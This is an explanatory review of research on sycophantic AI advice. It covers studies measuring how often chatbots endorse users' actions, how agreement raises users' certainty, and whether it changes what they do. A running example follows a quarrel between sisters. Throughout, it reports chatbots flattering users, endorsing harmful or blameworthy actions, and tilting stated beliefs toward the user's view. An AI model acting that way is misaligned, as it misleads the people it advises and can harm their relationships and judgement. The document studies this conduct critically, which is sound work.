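# Does sycophantic AI advice change what people do? The evidence from reassurance to action

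## What agreeable advice is and what counts as acting on it

In research on artificial intelligence, sycophancy means the tendency of an AI system to agree with, flatter or validate a user more than the situation warrants. These systems are mostly chatbots such as ChatGPT, which run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text from very large collections of it. Early studies treated sycophancy as a cause of factual error, as when a user insists on a wrong answer and the chatbot agrees. Researchers have since turned to personal advice, where a chatbot can wrongly side with the user and the mistake can't be looked up in a reference book. Many people ask for such advice. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which nearly half of American adults under 30 had asked an AI about a relationship.

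Much of the concern about agreeable advice is that a person who comes away convinced she was right may act on that belief. Experimenters have mostly measured how people feel after such advice and what they intend to do next. Only a few have also recorded what people did.

Suppose a woman cancelled her sister's birthday dinner two hours beforehand because she was tired. Her sister, who had cooked for six, called her selfish, and they have not spoken for three days. The woman tells a chatbot all this, says she is inclined to leave things as they are, and asks whether she should apologise. An affirming reply might be, "You did what you needed to do, and you don't owe anyone an apology for looking after yourself." A candid one might be, "That sounds like a miserable few days. But she had cooked and you gave her almost no notice, so I think you owe her an apology for that, even if 'selfish' was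 unkind."

### Warmth, endorsement and agreement on facts

The candid reply is the more sympathetic of the two, even though it tells her she was wrong. Warmth towards a person, endorsement of what they did and agreement with a factual claim are separate properties of a reply, although people commonly call all three "agreeable" when they talk about chatbots.

Agreement on facts is the easiest kind to test. In *Alignment Without Understanding*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) give the example of a chatbot that confirms a user's claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia. They distinguish sycophancy from hallucination, which means producing statements with no basis in reality or the available data, because a sycophantic reply can be completely accurate and still be meant to please the user.

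The quarrel differs from the Sydney example because the woman asserts no checkable falsehood; she assumes that being tired was reason enough. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) argued that older tests miss such cases entirely and proposed a wider definition, based on the sociologist Erving Goffman's notion of face, the self-image that a person tries to keep up in company. A socially sycophantic reply protects face too much, either by approving of the user when approval is misplaced or by sparing her a correction she needs. In one of their examples, a user found no bins in a park, left bags of rubbish on a tree branch and asked whether that was wrong. A human respondent said yes, since the missing bins meant that visitors should take their rubbish home. OpenAI's GPT-4o commended the user's intention to clean up.

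Social sycophancy means affirming a user's actions, perspective or self-image, as distinct from agreeing with a factual claim. A reply can even be socially sycophantic while contradicting the user. If the woman had written "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot had answered that she did what was right for her, it would have disagreed with her statement but still validated her. Cheng, Lee and colleagues use almost the same example. They measure endorsement with an action endorsement rate, which is the share of replies that affirm the user's action among those that take a clear position on it. The models they tested had a much higher rate than humans did.

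Researchers disagree about whether warmth counts as sycophancy. The 2025 paper by Cheng and colleagues includes "emotional validation", meaning reassurance and empathy without criticism, among its five sycophantic behaviours. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, object that this treats deserved sympathy as a fault and so rewards models that are correct but cold. Their test scores the substance of an answer and the treatment of the person separately. In their example, a team lead is angry about a colleague's missed deadline and suspects sabotage. A chatbot can acknowledge the anger and still point out that a missed deadline does not establish intent.

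Separating warmth from agreement seems the better choice for studying what people do, and some experimental evidence supports it. In a study of 804 people, Cheng and colleagues varied the content of a reply (endorsing or disapproving) independently of its style (warm and human-like, or neutral and machine-like). The content affected how right readers felt they were and how willing they were to make amends, but the style had no significant effect on either. These were single replies to imagined dilemmas, so the result doesn't show what warmth might do over months of use. Warmth and agreement can also be hard to tell apart in practice. Du and colleagues describe a user furious with a colleague and a reply assuring the user of being "absolutely right to be that angry". The reply shows warmth by acknowledging the anger, but it also agrees with the user that the anger is justified.

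Candid advice states what the adviser's assessment supports, even if that is that the user is wrong. The scoring rules written by Pulipaka and colleagues help to make this definition more specific. The conclusion has to be easy to find, so a reply that opens with "the draft looks good" and buries a serious objection among small edits fails. Insistence alone should not change the assessment, so it stays the same if the woman writes back "I need you to take my side". The adviser should reconsider when given new facts, such as that her sister had moved the dinner forward a day without asking her. The decision remains hers throughout.

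Candid advice is therefore sometimes agreeable. If the sister had been wholly at fault, "you have nothing to apologise for" would be the candid answer, and a chatbot that found fault with the woman anyway would be wrong. So agreement alone doesn't show that advice is sycophantic. Researchers also need a standard for what the case warrants, and they often use crowd judgments, such as votes on an online forum where people describe a dispute and ask who was in the wrong.

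### From the reply to its consequences

Several steps lie between a chatbot's reply and anything that happens between the sisters, and researchers measure each in a different way.

| Link | In the quarrel | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Reply | The chatbot endorses her silence | Ratings of the text |
| Feeling | She feels understood | Rating scale |
| Judgement | She is surer that she was right | Rating scale |
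| Intention | She says she will not apologise | Stated intention |
| Action | She does not ring | Incentivised choice, self-report at follow-up, or observed act |
| Consequence | The sisters drift apart, or make up anyway | Well-being and relationship questionnaires |

Reassurance includes both a feeling of being understood or supported after a conversation and a judgement that one is in the right. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate how much a chatbot supported them emotionally, recognised their strengths and gave them confidence. Cheng, Lee and colleagues asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how far they felt "in the right" and how willing they were to apologise, take the initiative or change their own behaviour. The willingness ratings measure intention, which is what a person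 says they will do before they have had the chance to do it. Participants give all of these ratings within minutes of the conversation, and their answers have no consequences for them.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave participants 30 kinds of decision, most of them incentivised, meaning that real money was at stake. In one, a participant holds $3 and decides how much to send to a stranger, knowing that the experimenters will double the gift but that it has a one in ten chance of being lost. This is a real choice, but it is small and comes straight after the chat, without the delay and awkwardness of an action such as ringing a sister.

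The easiest way to find out what people did later is to ask them. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, asked people two to three weeks after a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o whether they had followed its advice. Their answers are self-reported behaviour, which can be inaccurate because people misremember or want to give the expected answer. Observed behaviour is what the researcher recorded them doing. The strictest example comes from an experiment on persuasion, in which a chatbot tried to win people over to a cause. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, counted a petition as signed only when the participant had gone to a separate website, entered a first name, last name and email address, agreed to receive updates and clicked the final button.

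Studies need to measure consequences separately from actions, because people can follow advice and be no better off. Luettgau and colleagues did this by combining health and mood questionnaires into one well-being score. An effect at one stage also doesn't guarantee an effect at the next, especially between intention and action, because people often fail to do what they intended (the intention-behaviour gap).

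### What she would have done anyway

Suppose the woman receives the affirming reply and does not ring her sister. If a researcher asks two weeks later whether she followed the advice, she will honestly say yes. But she was inclined to leave things alone before she opened the chatbot, so the reply may have changed nothing. Or she might have softened by the weekend and rung if the reply hadn't stopped her. The researcher would record the same thing in both cases. She acted on the advice in a meaningful sense only if she would have behaved differently without it, and nobody can observe that.

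It is easier to tell whether someone has acted on candid advice. If the chatbot recommends an apology and she makes one, she has departed from her initial leaning, the option she favoured before receiving advice. She might have changed her mind without the advice, but there is at least a visible change to explain.

The difficulty shows up in a standard tool of advice research. Weight on advice is how far a person moves from a first estimate towards the adviser's, as a share of the distance between them:

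weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (adviser's estimate − first estimate)

When the adviser simply repeats the person's own estimate, the bottom of the fraction is zero and the measure has no value at all.

A good deal of apparent compliance can probably arise without any influence. Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants which way they were leaning before each decision, and some then decided without any chat. In this group, the leaning predicted the average choice in all 30 tasks, and the difference was statistically significant in 29. People would therefore appear to follow a chatbot's advice even if it merely echoed their leanings. The follow-up by Luettgau and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% reported having followed the advice, but so did 59.5% of a control group who had only chatted about their hobbies.

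The gap between those two figures is 16.1 percentage points, which the paper also describes as a 27% increase because 16.1 is 27% of 59.5. Even this gap is a poor guide to how much behaviour the advice caused. The control group reported on different advice, about hobbies, so their answers don't show how many people with a health or career problem would have taken the recommended step unprompted.

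The effect of agreeable advice is often an omission, such as an apology never made, which is even harder to detect because it shows up only when groups are compared. Cheng, Lee and colleagues had participants write a letter to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had received disapproving replies, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic ones. Writing a letter at a researcher's request is closer to phoning the other person than giving a rating is, but it is still quite different from making the call.

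Such comparisons depend on randomisation, which means assigning people to groups by chance so that the groups are alike on average except for the treatment. They are more trustworthy if researchers preregister them, filing their hypotheses and planned analyses before they see the data so that they cannot later choose an analysis that favours their hypotheses. Cheng, Lee and colleagues preregistered their three experiments but describe their analysis of the letters as exploratory, so that result deserves less weight than their main ones.

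Conlon and Schwardmann deal more directly with the problem that researchers cannot observe what people would have chosen without the advice. They define the polarisation of choices as the difference in average final choice between people who initially leaned in opposite directions, and they compare it between people who used a chatbot and people who decided alone. If agreeable advice pushes people further in the direction they already leaned, the chatbot group should end up more polarised.

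### Compared with what

The 25-point difference between the letters doesn't show how much either one changed what people did. Suppose that 35 of every 100 women in our case ring their sister after an affirming reply and 60 after a challenging one. If 60 would have rung with no chatbot at all, the affirming reply prevented 25 calls on balance. If only 35 would have, the affirming reply had no net effect and the challenging one led to 25 more calls. A study with only those two groups can't distinguish between these possibilities.

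Researchers can compare a sycophantic condition, in which they instruct the chatbot to affirm the user, with three others. Comparing it with a challenging condition, where the chatbot questions the user, shows how much the choice between two opposed styles matters, but not how much each style contributes to the difference. Comparing it with a neutral condition, where the chatbot stays impartial, isolates what affirmation adds to an otherwise similar conversation. Comparing it with a no-AI condition shows whether a person is worse off for having consulted the chatbot, which is probably what many readers want to know. Conlon and Schwardmann make this point about the work of Cheng, Lee and colleagues, who compared the sycophantic chatbot with one that disapproved of the user's conduct.

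Ibrahim and colleagues ran all four conditions side by side for three weeks and gave the three chatbots identical instructions on tone and format. Their findings show how much a result can depend on the comparison condition. In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not lead people to blame the other party in a conflict more than one with a neutral chatbot did. Cheng, Lee and colleagues had found that people felt more in the right after sycophantic replies than after disapproving ones. The two studies measured somewhat different outcomes, so this is not a direct test, but their results are compatible if part of the earlier effect came from the disapproval.

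Neutral replies are hard to write, however. Cheng, Lee and colleagues left out a neutral group because readers often took "neutral" replies as quiet approval. The woman in our case, already disposed to do nothing, might well take "there are good arguments on both sides" as permission. Ibrahim and colleagues tried to avoid this by having the model draft a reply and then using a second pass to remove any validating language. To the extent that readers still take a neutral reply as approval, comparing an affirming reply with it will understate the effect of affirmation.

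Studies that use rating scales usually report differences as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average. In the three-week study, people with the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 in the neutral group, a d of 0.20. For measures repeated over the weeks, Ibrahim and colleagues divided by the standard deviation of people's average scores, and for one-off measures by the standard deviation of single answers. Averages vary less than single answers, so the same raw difference gives a larger d for the repeated measures.

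## How often chatbots side with people who ask for advice

Cheng and colleagues reported in *Science* in March 2026 that AI models affirmed people's actions 49% more often than humans did. The figure comes from Study 1, which had no participants. The researchers sent prompts to 11 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, and counted how often the replies endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

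The researchers used three collections of prompts. The first held 3,027 open questions about personal matters, each with a human answer. The second held 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where users vote on who was at fault in a dispute. In every case, the verdict went against the poster. The third held 6,560 sentences mentioning a potentially harmful action, in 20 categories that include deception, self-harm and damage to a relationship. In one, the writer is thinking of pretending that they sent some documents and that these came back in the post.

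The models' average endorsement rate on the open questions was 48% above the human rate of 39%. They judged the author not at fault in 51% of the Reddit posts, compared with 0% for the forum, and endorsed the action in 47% of the problematic statements. These results are hard to compare directly because the denominators and the human comparisons differ.

### How a reply becomes a number

Cheng and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4o, to judge replies to the open questions and the problematic statements. For each prompt and reply, it chose whether the reply openly endorsed the action, openly disapproved of it, implicitly endorsed it, or was neutral or irrelevant. A reply implicitly endorses an action if it helps the user without commenting on the action. For example, if the woman who cancelled her sister's dinner asked for a short message saying she needed space, and the chatbot just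 wrote one, GPT-4o would probably label the reply an implicit endorsement. The researchers calculated the action endorsement rate only from replies that openly endorsed or disapproved of the action.

They left out the other two groups because even people could not reliably tell them apart. In an October 2025 preprint of the same paper, Cheng and colleagues report that they had two trained students label 800 prompts and replies. The students agreed on 49% of them when using four labels, and on 84% when only open endorsement and open disapproval counted. On that simpler distinction, the students also agreed well with GPT-4o, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.70 for one student and 0.86 for the other (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). This gives some reassurance about using GPT-4o as the judge when it was also one of the 11 models tested.

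However, they dropped the large majority of replies. The table uses the preprint's counts to show each type of reply to the open questions as a share of all replies.

| Adviser | Openly endorsed | Openly disapproved | Neither | Action endorsement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 12% | 19% | 68% | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 19% | 2% | 79% | 91% |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 4% | 57% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 18% | 5% | 77% | 79% |
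| Mistral-7B | 11% | 3% | 86% | 77% |

Humans and models differ most in how often they disapprove. Across all 11 models, 25% of replies openly endorsed the action, about twice the human share, but only 3% openly disapproved, about a sixth of the human share. Mistral-7B, a small model, endorsed slightly less often than humans did but still has an action endorsement rate of 77%, because it hardly ever criticised anyone. GPT-4o and GPT-5 have the same rate, although GPT-5 openly endorsed the user's action twice as often. The rate therefore shows how often replies that take a position endorse the action, not how often a person asking for advice will be told she was right.

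The same caution applies to the 47% for problematic statements, which excludes the more than three quarters of replies that fell into categories the researchers dropped. Of all replies, only about one in ten openly endorsed the action. GPT-5's rate was 57%, but that is based on 502 of about 6,400 replies, and 4% of the total openly endorsed the action. These lower shares probably understate the problem, because they leave out every reply that helped with a harmful plan without praising it. When Cheng and colleagues also counted implicit endorsements, the models still endorsed the actions more often than humans did.

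For the Reddit posts, the researchers told each model to answer only with the forum's abbreviation for "at fault" or "not at fault", so every reply took a position and none had to be dropped. When they repeated the test, letting the models answer freely and using GPT-4o to judge the replies, the average rose from 51% to 56%.

### What "49% more often" means

The published 48% must be a difference in percentage points. The counts in the preprint put the models' average on the open questions at 87%, which is 48 points above the human rate of 39% and more than twice as high. A rate 48% higher than 39%, in the ordinary sense, would be about 58%. The Decoder, a technology news site, also reads the *Science* chart as showing percentage points, with individual models between 38 and 55 points above the human line.

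The headline figure of 49% appears to be in percentage points too. It is very close to the simple average of 48, 51 and 47, and it can't be a ratio that includes the Reddit posts, because the human rate for those is zero and a ratio to zero is undefined. If it is that average, it also relies on a human endorsement rate of zero for the problematic statements, although the researchers collected no human replies to them. Anyone who reads 49% as a ratio will underestimate the gap on everyday questions, where the comparison with humans is most informative.

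### Who the humans were

The human answers to the open questions came almost entirely from Reddit. According to the preprint, 1,847 of the 3,027 questions came from a forum for practical tips, 983 from one about relationships and 158 from a general advice forum. Professional advice columnists supplied the other 39. When a question had many replies, the researchers usually took the one with the most votes.

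The 39% describes popular comments by strangers, who never have to see the person again and may win votes by being blunt. In one of the paper's examples, a person writes about growing close to a younger colleague, and the human reply includes "You're not just selfish. You're deluded." Claude, given the same post, wrote that keeping a distance from the colleague "shows your integrity". A friend might well have disapproved too, but probably in gentler words. A counsellor might have asked questions and given no verdict, and the judge would have labelled many such replies neutral. The comparison shows that models take the user's side far more often than popular Reddit comments do, but Study 1 has no data on how models compare with the people a user would otherwise have asked.

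The 0% for the r/AmITheAsshole posts results from the researchers' decision to use posts in which the forum had blamed the poster, so it doesn't really measure human behaviour. A second group of humans, or any other adviser who sometimes disagreed with the forum, would score above zero, and a coin toss would score 50%. To tell a model that favours the user from one that is bad at judging disputes, one would also need its answers to posts in which the forum had cleared the poster. A model that wrongly condemned half of those posters would be unreliable but not sycophantic. Cheng and colleagues say that their result holds with other baselines, such as the judgments of paid online workers. They also caution that the forum may reflect the norms of a particular population, and they state in the preprint that they did not set out to define how a model ought to behave.

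### How sycophancy looks to a reader

Study 1 classifies replies by what they say about an action. Psychologists have also begun to measure how sycophantic a chatbot seems to people. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) reduced 30 statements about a chatbot's behaviour to eight over three studies with 877 participants. Each participant read a conversation between a user and a chatbot and rated the statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

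The eight statements fall into three groups. Uncritical agreement covers whether the chatbot supported the user's viewpoint, which raises the score, and whether it disagreed or questioned assumptions, which lowers it. Obsequiousness covers excessive flattery, eagerness to please and attempts to win the user's favor. Excitement covers enthusiasm about the conversation. In the second and third studies, participants read chats with a bot that the researchers had instructed either to agree with and flatter the user or to challenge them.

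| Average rating (1 to 5) | High-sycophancy bot, study 2 | Low-sycophancy bot, study 2 | High-sycophancy bot, study 3 | Low-sycophancy bot, study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole scale | 4.09 | 2.70 | 3.94 | 2.92 |
| Uncritical agreement | 4.46 | 2.70 | 4.20 | 3.01 |
| Obsequiousness | 3.82 | 2.17 | 3.64 | 2.37 |
| Excitement | 3.93 | 3.51 | 4.01 | 3.61 |

In the second study, the gap on the whole scale is a Cohen's d of 2.32, which is very large for psychology. Readers could easily tell the bots apart. Excitement contributed little to the gap because the challenging bots also seemed fairly enthusiastic, which fits the earlier evidence that warmth and endorsement can vary separately. However, readers tended to rate uncritically agreeable bots as more empathetic, while they trusted obsequious ones less.

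The raters read other people's conversations, and people may be slower to notice flattery when their own conduct is at issue. After the live chats in Cheng and colleagues' experiment, participants described the affirming chatbot as objective or unbiased about as often as the disapproving one. The scale study also compared two deliberately opposed bots, so the size of the gap doesn't show where an ordinary chatbot would fall between them.

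Rehani and colleagues then had three language models rate 838 such conversations. The models' average ratings for the two kinds of bot differed by 2.0 to 2.4 points, compared with 1.0 to 1.4 points for the human readers. The comparison is rough because the people had read only a small selection of these conversations. It suggests that a language model used as a judge can rank chatbots correctly but still rate them further apart than people do. This matters because most large comparisons of models depend on such judges.

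### Whether newer models are different

Cheng and colleagues tested their 11 models between March and August 2025. They used a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which predates the update that OpenAI withdrew after complaints about flattery, so that update can't explain the model's score.

Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 standard messages to 54 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek, Mistral, Alibaba and xAI. Each of the 30 decisions in their experiment on choices appeared in two messages, with the user leaning in opposite directions. For example, the user is inclined to send a stranger a substantial sum in one message, and little or nothing in the other. A judge model counted the arguments in each reply for and against the user's leaning. An impartial adviser would give much the same arguments both times, so this method needs no human baseline.

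The researchers found no clear tendency for newer models to be more sycophantic. The chatbot in their own experiment was about as sycophantic as the average model on the market, and in full conversations 62% of the arguments it raised supported the user's leaning. The comparison over time has limits. In about a quarter of cases the judge found no relevant arguments, and the researchers scored these as an even 50%, which may make models look more alike than they are. They also rated only each model's first reply, and most of the decisions were about money or policy. A chatbot that gives both sides of an investment decision might still side with the user in a family dispute.

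The most recent figures come from Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, who compared 18 models in August 2026. They tested agreement on factual claims, such as whether social media use makes teenagers more anxious. For each of 349 claims they generated prompts from users who seemed to believe it, doubt it or have no firm view, and judge models estimated how much confidence the prompt and the reply each expressed. The researchers then fitted a line for each claim:

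log-odds of the model's expressed belief = a + b × log-odds of the user's expressed belief

The log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), which gives extra weight to changes near certainty. The Pander Score is the average of b multiplied by 100, so a score of zero means the user's opinion makes no difference to the answer. Among the flagship models, scores in conversation ranged from about zero for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to 28 for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. With a score of 28, on a claim where the model would otherwise express even odds, the probability it expresses rises from about 40% to about 60% when the user's apparent belief rises from 20% to 80%.

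All the models did worse when the user assigned a task that assumed a doubtful claim was true. Flagship scores then ranged from 17 to 70, and Claude Fable 5's score rose to 19. Botas and colleagues counted only tasks where the truth of the claim clearly mattered to the user. Similarly, a chatbot giving personal advice might answer "should I apologise?" candidly but still write, on request, a message explaining why the user owes no apology. Study 1 would have excluded many such replies as implicit endorsements.

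The ranking of the models is more dependable than their scores, because in conversation every model scored 8 to 22 points higher on prompts written by one language model than on those written by another. Low scores on factual claims also do not establish that a model is candid about personal conduct, where there is no accepted fact to rely on. The results show that current models differ widely, so an average from 2025 is a poor guide to what any one of them will say today.

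Some experiments on people are more likely than others to go out of date when developers replace their models. Cheng and colleagues used GPT-4o in their live-chat experiment but instructed it to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable". When they gave the same conversations to ordinary GPT-4o and GPT-5, those models endorsed the user's actions at rates close to those of the instructed version. The experiment therefore estimates how a given degree of affirmation affects people, and that estimate need not go out of date when the model is replaced. It is much less certain how often people now encounter that degree of affirmation. Studies of an ordinary chatbot, such as the follow-up by Luettgau and colleagues with GPT-4o, are more likely to go out of date because they measure the combined effect of one model's agreeableness and the quality of its advice, and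 both may have changed since.

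## How agreement makes people feel reassured and certain

Reassurance has two parts, feeling understood and becoming surer that one is right, and either can occur without the other. A dry list of reasons for staying at home when tired might convince the woman who cancelled her sister's dinner that she was right without comforting her. The two effects also seem to have different causes.

### Feeling understood

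Ibrahim and colleagues first looked at where people hope to find different kinds of support. They asked 228 American adults to describe a personal situation on which they wanted advice and to rate how important it would be to receive each of four kinds of support. About half were thinking of a particular person they would normally talk to, and the rest were thinking of an AI chatbot. The four kinds were emotional support (understanding and care), esteem support (validation and recognition of one's strengths), informational support (practical advice and new perspectives), and certainty (confidence and clarity about next steps).

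In a second study, 391 other people discussed a situation of their own with a sycophantic or neutral chatbot, then rated how much of each kind of support it gave them. The table shows both sets of results as Cohen's d.

| Kind of support | How much more people wanted it from someone close than from AI | How much higher people rated the sycophantic chatbot than the neutral one |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional | 0.77 | 0.54 |
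| Esteem | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Certainty | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Informational | −0.04 (not significant) | 0.07 (not significant) |

The sycophantic chatbot had its largest advantage in the two kinds of support that people mostly look for in friends and family, but people did not find it more informative. The difference in esteem support was sizeable (d = 0.73). If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had used the sycophantic chatbot would have rated esteem support higher about 70% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The other chatbot was neutral, not critical, so the gap is probably due to affirmation itself. Nobody in the study rated a friend, so it doesn't show that the chatbot gave as much support as a friend would have.

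Support of this kind might make people less inclined to talk to anyone else. In a third study, 592 people named a friend, relative or romantic partner they would normally turn to. They then discussed their situation with one of the two chatbots and said how they expected a conversation with that person to go. Those who had used the sycophantic chatbot felt more strongly that they had already talked the matter through enough (d = 0.26) and expected that making the other person understand them would take more effort (d = 0.18). Both effects are small, and they concern a conversation that had not yet happened. Both were somewhat larger among people who had named a friend or relative than in the full sample.

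People also prefer to keep talking to a chatbot that agrees with them, even after trying the alternatives. Ibrahim and colleagues gave 500 people three short conversations each, with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot labelled only as Models A, B and C. When asked which one they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with about a third expected by chance. These people were especially likely to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice, and people who chose the challenging chatbot more often said theirs gave the most objective advice. So a preference for an agreeable chatbot is weak evidence that people intend to follow its advice.

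### Becoming more certain

The certainty row in the table shows how participants rated the confidence and clarity the chatbot offered them. A person can rate these highly without becoming surer of her own view. When Ibrahim and colleagues asked about people's own certainty during their three-week study, the sycophantic group felt more certain than the challenging group but not significantly more certain than the neutral one.

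Stronger evidence that agreement makes people more certain comes from political conversations. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 participants in total. They measured how sure people were of an opinion (certainty) and how far the opinion lay from the middle of the scale (extremity). The paper was still a preprint without peer review in January 2026, according to Hedrih (2026) in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, and Ibrahim and colleagues still cited it as a preprint later that year.

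In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with a version instructed to affirm their view, another with a version instructed to question it, and a third with the unmodified model. A control group talked about owning dogs and cats. Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that the affirming chatbot raised the extremity of participants' views by 2.68 percentage points and their certainty by 4.04. The questioning chatbot lowered extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group, and Rathje and colleagues found that such chatbots also reduced certainty.

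These shifts are modest and followed one short conversation. The affirming and questioning groups seem to have ended up about five points apart in extremity, and nearly half of that gap came from the questioning. GPT-4o without special instructions did not significantly raise extremity, although the researchers had predicted it would.

The second experiment used GPT-5 and extended the design to abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. In the third, with 1,183 people and models from three companies, Rathje and colleagues tested which part of sycophancy was responsible for its effects. They made some of the chatbots supply facts and limited the others to validating or disagreeing. Among people whose chatbot supplied facts, those who talked to the sycophantic version had more extreme opinions afterward than those who talked to the disagreeable one. The researchers found no such difference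 when the chatbots didn't supply facts. How much people enjoyed the conversation, however, depended mainly on validation.

If the same is true of personal quarrels, "that sounds like a miserable few days" would comfort the woman without making her much surer that she was right. Reasons would make her surer than sympathy would, for example that she was too exhausted to be good company, or that "selfish" was an unkind word. Both may be true, and the harm would come from leaving out that her sister had already cooked for six. This extrapolates from politics, but it fits the earlier finding by Cheng and colleagues that endorsement changed how strongly people felt they were in the right, while a warm style did not.

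Rathje and colleagues also found that sycophantic chatbots made people more likely to rate themselves better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. That result may not be robust, because Ibrahim and colleagues found no significant difference between their sycophantic and neutral groups on a similar measure after three weeks.

Participants mostly failed to notice the sycophantic chatbots' bias. They saw these chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. Subtler agreement may be even harder to detect. Sun and Wang found that people often saw an AI as more authentic when it shifted its stance slightly towards theirs, according to the University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?*

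### How a careful reasoner goes wrong

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) show that a chatbot's agreement can make people more certain even without vanity or wishful thinking. The user in their model is an ideal Bayesian reasoner, who revises her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires and has no bias towards her own opinion. Her only mistake is to assume that the chatbot's examples are a fair sample of the world.

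Such a reasoner gives each hypothesis h a probability and updates it when she receives new data d:

p(h | d) ∝ p(d | h) × p(h)

Data support a hypothesis more strongly the more probable they would be if it were true. An unbiased adviser draws examples from the world as it is, but the sycophantic adviser in the model first learns which hypothesis the user favours and then draws the examples one would expect if that hypothesis were true.

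To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the woman thinks there is a 60% chance that she was right and a 40% chance that she was at fault, or odds of 1.5 to 1. She assumes that three in four of the considerations bearing on the quarrel would favour her if she was right, but only one in four would if she was at fault. Each consideration in her favour therefore triples her odds of being right, and each one against her divides them by three.

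Now suppose she was at fault. An unbiased adviser who raises four considerations typically offers one in her favour and three against. Her odds become 1.5 × 3 ÷ 27, or about 0.17, a probability of 14%. A sycophantic adviser who has heard that she thinks she was right typically offers three in her favour and one against. Her odds become 1.5 × 27 ÷ 3 = 13.5, a probability of 93%. After four more considerations in the same proportion, she is over 99% sure.

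Batista and Griffiths also prove that a sycophantic adviser does not change the average belief across many users. Suppose 100 women are in the same position, all 60% sure that they were right. In the model, the probability that someone voices a hypothesis equals how likely they think it is, so 60 of them tell the chatbot that they were right and 40 that they were at fault. After the chatbot gives each woman one consideration, 55 will typically have heard something in their favour (45 of the 60 and 10 of the 40), and they are now 82% sure that they were right. The other 45 have heard something against themselves and are now 33% sure, so the average is still 60%.

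As the conversations continue, the 60 become almost certain they were right and the 40 become almost certain they were at fault. Each feels that she has gathered evidence and reached a conclusion, but her conclusion depends entirely on what she said at the start, not on whether cancelling the dinner was wrong.

A woman who knew how the adviser chose its considerations could ignore them and stay at 60%. The model therefore assumes that people don't make this correction, and the participants who thought sycophantic chatbots were unbiased seem unlikely to have made it. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses modelling and simulation to extend a similar argument to people who become dangerously confident in outlandish beliefs after long conversations.

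### Looking for a rule with an agreeable partner

Batista and Griffiths tested their prediction with a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. They showed 557 people the sequence 2-4-6 and asked them to work out the rule behind it. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but 2-4-6 also suggests narrower rules, such as "increases by 2". In Wason's original task, people mostly tested sequences that fitted their own guess, such as 8-10-12, and so learnt little. In the new version, a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 supplied the sequences. Over three rounds, participants stated a rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct.

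| Sequences from the chatbot | Found the rule | Average change in confidence, first to third round |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen to fit the participant's guess (8-10-12 for "increases by 2") | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Ordinary GPT-5.1, with no instructions on choosing them | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| Chosen to contradict the guess (2-8-14) | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

The paper's headline result is that people discovered the rule five times as often with unbiased, random sequences (29.5%) as with ordinary GPT-5.1 (5.9%). The difference is large, but the comparison was exploratory. Batista and Griffiths predicted in their preregistration that confirming sequences would lead to fewer discoveries than contradicting ones, but that difference (8.4% against 14.1%) was not statistically significant.

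The evidence on confidence is stronger. As the researchers had predicted, people became more confident after seeing confirming sequences and less confident after seeing contradicting ones (d = 1.04). The gap was about as large among those who never found the rule. Even random sequences left about 70% of people without the right answer, so they mainly showed people that their guess was wrong. The drop of 56.8 points is a little uncertain because 16.1% of that group gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those who saw confirming sequences.

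In a fifth group, the chatbot's instructions were to validate people's thinking enthusiastically, but they didn't specify which sequences to show. In this group, 11.8% found the rule, about twice the share with ordinary GPT-5.1, although the difference could be due to chance. Praise evidently wasn't what held people back. Ordinary GPT-5.1 may also have produced examples that fit people's guesses for some reason other than a tendency to please. Batista and Griffiths suggest that a model may treat a stated guess as a request to verify it.

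The experiment took the typical participant less than six minutes, and nobody had a stake in the answer. The woman in our case has her own memories of the evening and strong feelings about her sister, which might make her harder to sway or readier to accept whatever supports her. The experiment shows that selected examples can produce unfounded confidence, but not how much they would produce in a family quarrel.

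### Whether users reward accuracy

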